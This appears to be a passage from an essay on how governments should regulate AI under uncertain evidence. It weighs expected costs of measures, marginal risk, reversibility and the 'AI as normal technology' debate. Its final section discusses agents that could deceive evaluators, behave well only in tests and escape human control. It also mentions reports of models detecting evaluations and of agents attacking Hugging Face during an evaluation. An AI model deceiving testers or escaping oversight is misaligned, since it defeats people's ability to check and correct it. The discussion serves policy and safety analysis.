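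Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of the second kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most powerful systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. The goals emphasize documents because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court. Without a legal duty to keep such records, the evidence may never exist.

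By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five as of February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully met only one, by setting up an institute. Casper and colleagues expect the burden on developers to be light, because the biggest companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That reasoning applies less to smaller companies, which have made no such promises.

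A reporting rule also doesn't guarantee reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that Europe's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

### Does a theory count as evidence?

Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy, partly because five of its 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Rishi Bommasani, one of the 17, was later a lead writer of the report that Newsom requested after his veto, but that report did not demand proof of harm before regulation.

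Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that evidence includes theory, historical comparison, modelling and simulation as well as harms that have already happened. As an example, they note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They consider the science of AI too young for a standard as narrow as the randomised trials that medicine often relies on.

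The example is a good one, but it depends on earlier laboratory measurements. By 1945 physicists had studied how uranium and plutonium split, so their calculations started from known quantities. Even so, when scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the first explosion, their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons. Theory was a good guide to whether the bomb could work, but much less useful for predicting the size of the explosion.

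Most structural arguments about AI are weaker than a physicist's calculation from measurements of plutonium, because they depend on quantities that nobody has measured. The race model in *Racing to the precipice*, for example, depends on a figure for the enmity between developers. A government can accept theory as evidence and still give this model much less weight than the physicist's calculation.

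Bommasani and colleagues recommend that officials look at marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. They don't argue for or against any particular law, but because the evidence on many of these risks is inconclusive, they recommend rules that produce more evidence, including public disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. Casper and colleagues largely agree with them on this.

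### What a proof of possibility leaves out

Suppose a measure costs $5 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion. The measure is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. A proof that the disaster is possible shows only that its probability isn't zero. If the probability is 0.3%, the measure isn't worth its cost even if it removes the risk completely. If it's 2%, the measure is worth its cost only if it removes more than a quarter of the risk.

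Marginal risk matters for the same reason. If the chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon is 3% without AI and 3.4% with it, a rule that only restricts AI can lower the chance by at most 0.4 points, which is below the threshold. Better screening of laboratories that sell DNA might do more, because it would also reduce the 3% risk that exists without AI.

A larger possible loss makes action easier to justify, but it also counts against measures that might backfire. Some people argue that human extinction is so bad that any chance of it justifies action. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.0005 points, and almost any argument can meet it. But suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. It lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. If the chance of lowering the risk were slightly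 below 50%, the restriction would do more harm than good on average, and a larger loss would increase that harm.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base AI policy on this kind of calculation at all. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people will remain in control of it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no similar past events or precise model to work from, so estimates of its risk are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

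Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero but further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

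The case of asteroid 2024 YR4 suggests that rough probabilities can be useful. A 2% chance that it would hit Earth justified spending more telescope time on it, but not evacuating a city. A government that rejects a measure is acting as if the benefit were too small to justify it, whether or not it writes down an estimate.

It doesn't have to choose a single number, though. Suppose experts' estimates of how far some measure would lower the risk range from 0.01 to 10 percentage points, and the possible loss is still 1,000:

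| Cost of the measure | Reduction needed | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 points | Yes, on every estimate |
| 5 | 0.5 points | Depends on whom we believe |
| 200 | 20 points | No, on every estimate |

Disagreement among experts therefore matters only for the middle row. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar policy without using the numbers. They want governments to prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind those measures turned out to be wrong. They also object that some harms are hard to measure. For example, requiring a licence to develop AI restricts people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that many of them reasonably reject, and nobody knows how to quantify that harm.

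They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Most of the measures they list would help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early warning systems, stronger defences against hackers, more technical experts in government and legal protection for researchers. They reject "nonproliferation", which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it would be almost impossible to enforce and would leave many users dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all.

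One of their reassurances is itself a structural argument. They say that an organisation won't give a system important work until it has proved reliable at less important work, so a system that misreads its instructions will fail early. This is plausible for a bank choosing software. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with it, because the agents did their damage during an evaluation, before they had proved reliable.

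A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Yet it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences. When people with opposite premises support the same measure, a government doesn't need to settle which of them is right. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

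The writer Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of the dangers. He argued that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, which could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. But they said a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

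Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would achieve much, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A few months could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to repair their software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they worry more about what happens when governments try to make the restrictions last.

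Kapoor and Narayanan mostly chose precedents where governments went too far. In the 1990s, for example, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Casper and colleagues chose cases where governments waited too long, such as tobacco. Neither selection can show which mistake is more common.

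### When is it better to wait?

A government can often choose between acting now and learning more first. Suppose a structural argument implies that a measure costing 5 would lower the risk of losing 1,000 by 2 percentage points. If the argument is right, the measure prevents an expected loss of 20 and is worth 15 after its cost. If it is wrong, the measure does nothing and wastes 5. A free study could settle the matter within a year. The table shows the average gain from each choice, compared with never acting:

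| Choice | 20% chance that the argument is right | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | −1 | 3 |
| Act now, and recover 4 of the 5 if the argument is wrong | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Wait for the study, with no loss of protection | 3 | 6 |
| Wait for the study, and lose half the protection | 1 | 2 |

A measure that the government can't undo is worth taking only if the argument has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the government can reverse the measure and recover most of its cost, a chance of about 6% is enough. Waiting for a study of the argument is best if the delay doesn't reduce the protection the measure gives. If the delay would halve that protection, it is better to start with the reversible measure and cancel it if the results count against the argument.

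Real measures are seldom easy to classify as reversible or irreversible. A temporary licensing rule looks reversible, but agencies tend to outlive the reasons for creating them, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government power. Their own position has a similar weakness. They want governments to promote the open release of AI models cautiously and be ready to change course, but if a government later stops encouraging releases, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

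*Radical Optionality* makes a general case for keeping options open. It assumes that there is a real possibility AI will change the world within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, that what AI will be able to do is deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight is inevitable. If oversight is coming, a government that trains inspectors and learns how AI companies work will have more choices later. This preparation costs money even if it turns out not to be needed, so the case is strongest for skills that officials would need anyway.

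Governments can also decide in advance what would make them act. The *International AI Safety Report* describes frameworks that trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Either approach reduces the evidence dilemma if tests can detect the danger in time.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

Tests may not be able to show whether some future AI systems are safe. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about agents that plan over long periods far better than people can. Training such an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold gives it a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. The paper argues that long-term planning agents more generally have the same incentive to deceive people and resist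 control.

An agent that understood this would also have a reason to behave well in tests. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, asks how we can find out whether a system would try to escape human control without giving it the opportunity. A test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous, but good behaviour proves little if the opportunity is fake and the agent can tell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

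Researchers can check parts of this argument on existing systems. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues cited new evidence that models often detect when they are being evaluated, but described the effects as harmless so far. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) adds that models can change their behaviour in response, which makes safety testing harder. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the opposite danger, because a test meant to be sealed off gave the agents access to a real company.

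These findings support the claim about testing more than the claim about motives. Turner and Tadepalli pointed out that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. Current tests have also caught plenty of bad behaviour, although that is little evidence of how they would do against an agent clever enough to avoid being caught.

If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, the study in the table would provide no useful information, and the government would have no reason to wait for it. But being right about testing wouldn't make their claim about motives more likely to be true. Using the table's figures, a ban would still lose 1 on average if that claim had a 20% chance of being true, and would gain 3 if it had a 40% chance. So a government that can't test these agents still has to judge how likely they are to be dangerous, with less evidence.

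A temporary ban wouldn't solve this by itself, since the government would know no more when the ban expired than when it began. A ban would make sense if researchers had another way to learn while it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers can examine the inside of a system, which an attacker usually can't do to its target. If that let researchers recognise a plan to escape without giving the agent a chance to carry it out, a government could ban the most capable agents until the method was reliable, and then allow those that passed the examination.
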